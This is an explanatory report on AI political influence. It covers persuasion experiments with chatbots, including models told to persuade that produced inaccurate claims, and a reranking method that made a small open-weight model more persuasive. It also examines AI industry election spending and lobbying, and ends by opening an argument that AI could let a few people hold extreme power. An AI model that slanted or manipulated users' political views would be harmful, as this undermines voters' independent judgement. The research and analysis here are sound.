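A slant matters politically only if it changes what people think. Experiments show that a few minutes of conversation with an AI model can change people's views, but in most of these experiments the researchers told the model to be persuasive. Users rarely ask an assistant to change their political views and instead ask for information, such as what a ballot measure would do, so any influence comes from how the assistant describes it. There is much less evidence on that kind of influence.

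### Models with instructions to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes. On average they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Those who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message it had written.

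Opinions about well-known candidates seem harder to shift. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

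Lin and colleagues found larger effects than video advertisements usually have, but they took the figures for advertisements from earlier studies of different people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with advertisements more directly, using models from four companies. In the first experiment, 12,988 Americans talked with a chatbot, watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or saw something unrelated to politics. The chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or against a $15 minimum wage. The table shows how much each treatment raised the share of people who took its side.

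| Treatment | Immigration (percentage points) | Minimum wage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 |

The minimum-wage video failed to play, so the 5.9 figure comes from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. These percentages can't be compared with the points in the other experiments, because a small change of opinion can move someone from indifference to support. The chatbots also had far more time than the videos and typically wrote about 600 words per conversation.

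All four companies' models were more persuasive than the videos, and the differences between models ranked next to each other were within the margin of error. In a second experiment, with 6,157 people and newer models, chatbots argued both sides of each issue. Across the two experiments, Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation.

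### AI against expert persuaders

A campaign that can already hire skilled people gains little from a chatbot unless the chatbot is more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

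| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with control (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They picked the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they persuaded more. As coaching, 43 of them studied what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. None of the 275 people who took part in the first two studies was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

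Speed seems to explain the gap. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

People don't always do what they say in surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found, among 14,779 UK adults, that conversations with AI made people more willing to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The 2026 comparison with experts also gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Donating part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller sacrifice than voting against one's party.

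### Why a flood of claims works

Telling the model to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested in the 2025 experiments. It moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points, which is some evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal data.

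The strategy doesn't suit every model. When Chen and colleagues used the same instruction, it made GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive.

Telling models to concentrate on facts also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to do this, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people, because telling a model to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. Accuracy probably falls because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the listener thought their partner had made things up.

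The Spokesman-Review reports that in the election experiments, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. An AI tool checked the claims, so some of the difference could come from the checker.

### Slant without an instruction to persuade

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a setting closer to everyday use. The researchers secretly assigned each of 299 Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants used the model to learn about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to leave than ordinary marriage. They mostly treated it as a search engine, and about 81% of their first messages just asked what the subject was.

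Participants moved towards the model's political leaning even when it differed from their own. Democrats who talked with the conservative version became more favourable to conservative proposals than Democrats who talked with the neutral one. In another task, participants divided a city's budget, asked the model for comments and then revised their division. After talking with the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked with the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

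However, the slant was strong and artificial. Hidden instructions gave the model a political identity and specified which side to take on each topic, which is very different from an assistant mentioning one side's arguments a little more often. The budget task also made influence easier, since participants had to submit their plans for feedback and nearly half asked the model for its opinion.

On topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. An assistant may therefore shift opinion without any political instructions. But the study had no group that read about the topics elsewhere, so people might have moved just as far after reading an encyclopedia.

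*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) used history summaries from both Wikipedia and GPT-4o. According to the press release *AI biases can influence people's perception of history* (2026), 1,912 people read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), summaries that nobody had designed to persuade could still influence readers' social and political opinions, but the effects were modest.

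This is the best evidence here on an ordinary assistant, because it isolates a model's default slant and compares it with what people would otherwise have read. But the researchers chose the texts participants read, and those texts covered events few people feel strongly about. Someone using an assistant at home can ask for the other side or lose interest halfway through.

No study seems to have followed people who use different assistants in their own lives and measured how their views or votes changed. The Princeton test before the 2026 midterms used people's own ChatGPT accounts, but it examined ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on users. Simply comparing Grok users with Claude users would not show whether the assistants changed their opinions, since people may choose an assistant whose politics they already like. Researchers could instead give randomly chosen people free access to different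 assistants for several months before an election, or compare opinions before and after a provider suddenly changes its model, as xAI did with Grok in 2025.

### How quickly the effect fades

Most of an assistant's effect on users' opinions fades within weeks. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* found that about a third remained after more than a month.

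The longest follow-up comes from the study of expert persuaders. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

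A lasting change of 1.9 points from one conversation is still notable. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it weakens the common objection that participants were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Few people would keep that up for months. But the researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

The fading of an assistant's effect on opinion matters less if repeated conversations keep renewing it. Suppose one conversation a month moves someone by 2 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. The total then approaches 2/(1 − 0.4), or 3.3 points, just after a conversation and falls to 1.3 just before the next. This assumes the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which nobody has tested. People might get used to the arguments, or later conversations might reinforce arguments they had half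 forgotten.

### Warnings and labels

People become harder to persuade when they believe the model is against their side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

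Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it. Participants who saw the warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

The warning left most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect intact, and it didn't help people judge what was true. ChatGPT was defending the view of most economists, so participants who resisted it were more likely to keep a belief that economists consider wrong. A politician who calls an accurate assistant biased could also lead people to keep mistaken beliefs.

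A more general warning may also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested one that people read before the conversation. Knowing that a text comes from an AI seems to offer little protection. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers' opinions by 9.74 points on average, and labeling the messages as AI-written made no significant difference, although nearly all readers believed the label.

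A slant could therefore sway users more if they don't know about it. Fisher and colleagues found that participants who noticed the model's bias changed their opinions about as much as those who didn't, which suggests that people need to be warned before they start reading. But that comparison was not randomized, and the people who noticed the bias may have been those who saw the most of it.

### Who would have the conversation

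Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk about politics with an AI, but outside a study people do so only if they want to. Only 8% of US adults in Pew's October 2026 survey were using chatbots for election information. Many of them may have asked one factual question and left, whereas a typical conversation in the study of expert persuaders lasted 14 minutes.

The experiments give some reason to think people will keep talking to a chatbot. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges for the same pay, but on average they continued for seven. However, they had chosen to join a study, unlike a voter who gets an unexpected text from a campaign's chatbot.

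Using AI may also harm campaigns. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign contacts. People found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a person, and thought worse of the organization behind it. Chatbots were rated worse on five of six measures in both countries. The exception was willingness to take part in the conversation, so the study is better evidence that chatbots damage a campaign's reputation than that people will refuse to talk to them.

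Rival sources limit the effect too. In an experiment, the model has the participant's full attention and nobody argues against it, whereas a voter also hears from friends, news programmes and the other campaign. Most participants in these experiments did not know their human persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already knows and trusts.

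An assistant's effect on its users' opinions depends as much on the sources it replaces as on what it says. A mildly slanted assistant may make someone's views more balanced if they used to rely on a fiercely partisan website. People can also learn about politics from an assistant. In research by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in the 2026 study, conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet.

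### From one user to an electorate

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole electorate multiplies three numbers:

shift in the electorate = share of voters the provider reaches × share of those who discuss the election with its assistant × average change in their views

Suppose a provider reaches 40% of voters, 10% of them discuss the election with its assistant, and those users' views move by 2 points. The electorate then moves by 0.4 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.08 points. All three inputs are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with different ones.

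| Case | Reach | Discuss the election | Change in views | Shift in the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 10% | 2 points | 0.08 points |
| Weaker slant | 40% | 10% | 0.5 points | 0.02 points |
| Election talk becomes common | 40% | 50% | 2 points | 0.40 points |
| Election talk is common and one provider dominates | 80% | 50% | 2 points | 0.80 points |
| Model with instructions to persuade, measured at once | 40% | 10% | 13 points | 0.52 points |
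| The same model months later | 40% | 10% | 1.9 points | 0.08 points |

The last two changes in views come from the study of expert persuaders, but everything else in the table is invented. If points of opinion translated directly into votes, a shift of 0.08 points would be 80 votes in every 100,000. Each voter who switches from one main candidate to the other changes the gap between them by two, so the shift could reverse a result decided by less than 0.16 percentage points. The actual effect on votes depends on where people start, because someone who goes from 90 to 80 on a scale of support still votes for the same candidate, while a much smaller change can switch the vote of someone near the middle.

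The estimate depends most on how many people discuss elections with an assistant, because that number has the most room to grow. In the starting case, 4% of voters do so with this provider's assistant. That is not far from Pew's figure of 8% for all chatbots together, but the share could grow several-fold if assistants become people's usual source of information. The average change in views is unlikely to grow as much, and for an ordinary slant it may be well below 2 points.

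With several providers, the effects add up or cancel out. Suppose that each provider has its own users, that 10% of them discuss the election, and that every slant is worth 2 points:

- If one provider reaches 40% of voters and leans left, and another reaches 40% and leans right, the electorate does not move.
- If the right-leaning provider reaches only 20%, the electorate moves 0.04 points to the left.
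- If three providers reach 40%, 20% and 20% and all lean left, it moves 0.16 points to the left.

The shared left lean that most tests find would matter more than a larger lean in a single assistant with a strong rival on the other side. Opposed slants can also do harm. In the case where the electorate as a whole does not move, the two groups who discuss the election end up 4 points further apart.

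People who choose an assistant for its politics already agree with its slant, so their opinions have little room to shift. They may also stop hearing the arguments that would have changed their minds, an effect the formula doesn't include.

### Power for those who use persuasive AI and those who supply it

Large companies, wealthy campaigns and governments already spend heavily to influence opinion, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that more persuasive AI could make this spending more effective. Cheap access could instead narrow their advantage, since a small charity that can't afford canvassers could rent a chatbot that outperforms them.

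Suppliers could still gain power if all users had equal access. Imagine a referendum in which both campaigns rent the same model, but the provider allows it to argue only for Yes. The No campaign must rely on human debaters. Using the figures from the 2026 study, Yes would move the people it talks to by about 13 points and No would move the people it talks to by about 8, so the provider would give Yes a 5-point advantage without spending any money.

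In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, every model argued for the position it was assigned, so there is little sign that providers were preventing their models from arguing for one side of the issues tested. A provider could more subtly let its model argue for both sides, but less well for one of them. Both arguments might look competent on the page, so someone would have to measure their effect on listeners to detect the difference.

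Competition limits this power. All four companies' models outperformed the campaign videos, so a campaign that one provider refuses to serve can go to another, unless all of them refuse the same thing.

A propagandist who wants to avoid a large provider's safeguards could use an open-weight model and make it more persuasive by selecting among its draft replies. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained one model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 drafts at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

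Providers may keep some advantage through their training methods. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a later version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one thought to be the same size. By comparison, they estimated that using ten times as much computing power for training would add only 1.6 points. A provider that discovers a better method can keep it secret, which the researchers see as another way for influence to become concentrated.

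The biggest difference between users and suppliers may be their audience. A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, while the provider of a popular assistant already has them. If a campaign's chatbot moves people by 13 points but only 0.3% of voters talk to it, the electorate moves by about 0.04 points, half as much as in the starting case for a mildly slanted assistant. Open-weight models don't change this, because a voter who asks ChatGPT about a candidate gets an answer from OpenAI's model, however many other models campaigns can use.

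## How AI companies gain influence through money and dependence

A provider can gain political influence without changing anything its assistant says. It can spend on elections, lobby lawmakers, supply expertise they lack, promise investment to regions that want it, or provide services a government can't quickly replace. A large market share helps with each, because a company with many customers has money to spend, knows its own models better than any official does, and chooses where to build its next data centre.

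Election spending is the easiest of these forms of influence to study because super PACs must report what they raise and spend. These political committees may spend without limit on US elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In the 2026 midterms, two networks with ties to rival AI companies spent heavily, sometimes against each other.

### Two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the group wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it, with significant backing from Anthropic.

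Brockman and his wife gave their own money, whereas Anthropic gave a total of $40 million in company money to a nonprofit called Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money for elections. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because a group that can pay its staff and run its policy campaigns with restricted money can save its other donations for elections. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Public First Action had passed about $24 million to three super PACs.

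The two networks disagree less than their fight suggests. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They mainly disagree about whether one federal standard should replace state AI laws.

Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that Leading the Future's money had paid for both an ad praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and one praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. None of these ads mentioned AI, so voters learned nothing from them about the policies the donors wanted. The candidates' results are therefore weak evidence of what voters thought of those policies.

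### How much they spent

Published totals differ widely, mainly because they count different things. Leading the Future announced in April that its network had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit describes that sum as money committed. Federal filings cited in Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* show that the network's main committee had received only about $76 million by 14 October.

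| Amount | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Leading the Future network's announced fundraising | Axios |
| $125 million | Money to that network from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders | Koltai |
| About $76 million | Receipts of its main committee to 14 October | Libnanews |
| At least $54 million | The network's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
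| Over $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |

Pledges explain part of the gap between the first and third rows. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected. Some donors may also have paid other committees in the network directly.

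The main committee paid out $52 million by mid-October, but $47 million of that went to other committees. If it sends $20 million to an affiliate that spends it all on ads, adding the two reports gives $40 million, although only $20 million went to ads.

The two networks' totals for the midterms add up to at least $117 million, far more than the $79 million in the last row. The $79 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and is the better figure for spending on congressional races because it covers only those. The networks' totals can also include state races, such as the Florida governor's race, on which Leading the Future spent more than $2 million. They may also include overheads.

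The filings may not show where all the money went. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's investigation, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

Other parts of the technology industry spent much more. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Musk owns an AI company, but he also has interests in cars, rockets and social media, and nearly half of his money went to one Senate race in Texas. Counting his spending as AI money would make the AI industry's campaign look several times larger than it was. Koltai reports that political ad spending in the election had passed $11 billion, so the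 AI super PACs' $79 million was less than 1% of the total.

### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House of Representatives. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the support at $19 million, including spending by other groups that favour regulation. Sledge's analysis of the filings puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of the first two figures.

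Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future defeated its target, but Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised much the same regulation. In his victory speech he said he would take his cues from neither company. He is likely to vote much as Bores would have, though he may have less expertise in AI.

It is unclear whether the money changed the result. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. Within the AI industry, Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents. The attacks may have cost him votes, or the support may have helped him come second, but one election isn't enough to separate these effects. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

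### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Two super PACs linked to the network, American Mission and Building the Future, spent $4.8 million backing her, according to Stan. A day earlier, White (2026) had counted nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The lower total may not include late spending.

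Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Andrews will be the state's first Democratic senator in more than two decades. The industry's support may have hurt Graham's campaign, but the result alone doesn't show that it did.

But Republicans lost in many places that year. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. A Senate seat in Kansas also flipped to the Democrats, although AI groups had spent only $81,000 there, so a national swing could have been enough to defeat Graham.

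The money might still have hurt her. Andrews could use it to tie Graham to an unpopular industry. Kansas and South Carolina also differ in many other ways. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare Republicans who received AI money with Republicans who did not, in similar states and against similar opponents. Few such pairs are likely to exist.

### Why win rates say little

NDTV Profit reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported had won, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future had a higher success rate mostly because it supported many candidates in safe seats.

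A group can achieve a high win rate without affecting a single result. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates each have a 98% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 wins even if its ads have no effect, slightly more than the 41 that Leading the Future got. The real odds for Leading the Future's candidates are not known this precisely, but the example shows why its win rate is weak evidence that its spending made a difference.

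A donor may give to candidates who are sure to win because it wants their goodwill in Congress more than it wants to affect the result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) distinguishes the races that crypto and AI groups were always going to win from the competitive ones, where most of their money went to losing candidates.

Her headline figures, however, combine the two industries, so they need careful reading. By the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent against the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown. AI groups' own bets were much smaller.

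| Race | AI money | Did that side win? |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham, from groups linked to Leading the Future | No |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, from Alliance for a Better Future | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary, from Public First | No |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins, from Alliance for a Better Future | No |
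| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, from Leading the Future | No |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 against Buckhout, from Guardrails Alliance | Yes |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, from Public First | Yes |

The South Carolina figure is Stan's and the rest are White's. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI rules. The AI money was spent against a Republican in both rows where it was on the winning side, and for a Republican in the other five.

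That pattern suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. Stan cites a Fortune tally showing that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either camp lost. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. There are too few races to be sure, and many voters may not have known who paid for the ads.

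Money probably has more effect in primaries than in general elections, because primary voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries and about $10 million on the general election, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI and narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. The spending is more likely to have affected her result than one in a safe seat, though nobody knows how she would have done without it.

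Even in primaries, a high win rate can overstate how well political spending worked. White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, but 28% of their money went to the losing side. They often won where they spent little, and they lost some of the races where they spent the most.

### Whether the money frightens lawmakers

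An election campaign can influence legislation even if it doesn't change the election result. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive quoted by Rogelberg, thinks both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was signaling that it would attack anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First that it would support them.

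This kind of threat is cheap because the group pays only when it follows through. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, enough for about two more campaigns like the one against Bores, but many more lawmakers could worry about being the next target. If 30 of them each dropped a bill for that reason, the group would have stopped those bills without running any ads.

The tactic comes from the crypto industry. Fairshake built a large fund and used it to punish critics from either party and help its allies. White argues that its influence depended on fear, and that Brown's return to the Senate in 2026 gave lawmakers much less reason to fear it.

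So far, AI money does not seem to have bought reliable support. Byron Donalds won the Florida governorship with more than $2 million in support from Leading the Future, then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the ad about fighting MAGA, called for federal guardrails. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a state Senate seat after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill under White House pressure and attacking AI super PACs in his campaign.

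However, these are the politicians who spoke up, and someone who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. A better test would compare how many AI bills lawmakers introduced before and after the attack on Bores, and check whether the number fell most among those who feared a primary challenge. It would also have to allow for public opinion, which was moving the other way.

### The public backlash

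By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* also reports exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. That figure probably overstates how many people voted because of AI, since people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster asks about it. In research that Rogelberg cited in June, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen more than any other.

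Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, before the final push in South Carolina. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have preferred primaries, where the same spending has more effect. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

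Some of the resistance came from inside the industry. The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's donations had influence that ordinary voters lack, because AI companies compete fiercely for skilled staff. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, also distanced himself from the group and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again.

The industry's divisions also limited its influence. Neither network showed much influence in New York, where each faced an opponent with millions of dollars. But the networks spent against each other only where they disagreed. Both promote AI, and neither was likely to fund a candidate who wanted to stop its development. Voters who wanted that could find that neither side represented their view, even as the industry spent $79 million on Congress.

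### Lobbying and expertise

Lobbying can influence the details of a law, which voters seldom follow. For example, a company might accept a rule on safety testing but ask for a definition of "advanced model" that excludes its cheaper products. Lawmakers who lack technical staff may have to ask the companies what a definition would cover, and the answers can be accurate but selective.

In 2024, Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of California's Senate Bill 1047, an early attempt to regulate advanced AI, but the governor vetoed it. The company later endorsed other state bills. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might never have existed without Anthropic's support for such laws, so one company's lobbying may have provoked election spending by its rivals.

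Supporting regulation can also serve a company's interests. A large provider that already tests its models can meet a testing requirement more cheaply than a small competitor. The rule may still be good, but lawmakers should not treat the company's support as impartial advice.

The election may have made Congress slightly less reliant on company experts. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House. Public First had supported both. Lawmakers who understand the subject can question a company's claims more effectively, but one side of the industry had helped elect these two.

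Blocking a federal law is also easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one even if the House and the president support it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed to this requirement after the election. But it also creates a problem for his own side, because a national rulebook that overrides state laws would need 60 votes too. Until Congress passes one, states can keep writing their own laws.

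AI companies can also get policies they want from the president without going through Congress. *Trump’s super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (Schouten, 2026) reports that Brockman gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. The donation was almost a quarter of what the group raised between 1 July and 22 December. That December, Trump issued an executive order that seeks to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules. The industry wanted this, but the timing doesn't prove that the donation led to the order. Trump already favoured rapid AI development, and Brockman said he was supporting policies he agreed with.

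### Investment that regions want

A company planning a data centre can ask several regions to compete for it. Local politicians may offer tax breaks or lighter rules because they want the construction work and tax revenue and fear that another region will offer more. In theory, this gives an AI company influence over those politicians even if it never donates to them.

Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the 2026 midterms. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats in Texas and Ohio, where much of the construction is happening, used unease about data centres in their winning campaigns. A company's threat to build elsewhere works only if people want it to stay. As more places refuse, those that still agree can demand more in return, such as cheaper electricity for residents.

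### Who needed whom at the Pentagon

A government that depends on a supplier may have to accept its terms. The US military's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 tested this. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

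Anthropic had some leverage because the military was already using Claude. Trump's order allowed up to six months to phase it out, which suggests that the Pentagon couldn't replace it immediately. But such a short deadline also shows that the government thought it could manage without Claude. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order.

The government's leverage extended beyond its own contracts with Anthropic. A supply-chain label can make other military suppliers stop using Claude in their military work, so Anthropic risked losing customers that had no dispute with it. A provider with many business customers has more income to rely on in such a dispute, but it also has more customers that the government can pressure.

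Having several providers helped the government here because it could turn to another company. With only one provider, the Pentagon might have had to accept the restrictions or give up the technology. Whether that would have been better depends on one's view of the restrictions. Competition weakens a company's power to dictate terms to a government, including terms meant to protect the public from that government.

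### The White House accord

The accord that the White House reached with AI companies in September 2026 was voluntary, so no court can enforce the companies' promises. The government may not have wanted binding rules, or it may have needed the companies' cooperation and been unable to get more from them. The first explanation seems more likely, given Trump's support for the industry and his order against state regulation.

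Both sides could gain from such an arrangement. The president could show a worried public that he was acting on AI, and the companies could argue that their promises made new laws less urgent. A company that broke its promise would still risk bad publicity and perhaps the loss of federal contracts. The government had shown in its dispute with Anthropic that it was willing to use its purchasing power against a provider. But an administration can choose when to do that, whereas a law would apply to every company, regardless of its relationship with the president.

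## The argument that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree

The Pentagon could break with Anthropic partly because another company offered a replacement, and partly because soldiers and officials still did most of the Pentagon's work. Some researchers fear a future in which neither condition holds. They argue that AI could let a few people run an army, a government or an economy without needing anyone else's consent.

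### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers and companies have always needed many people to carry out their plans, and those people could refuse.
2. AI will eventually do most of that work.
3. AI systems will obey whoever controls them, and only a few people will control the best ones.
4. Nobody else will be able to stop those few people or undo what they have done.

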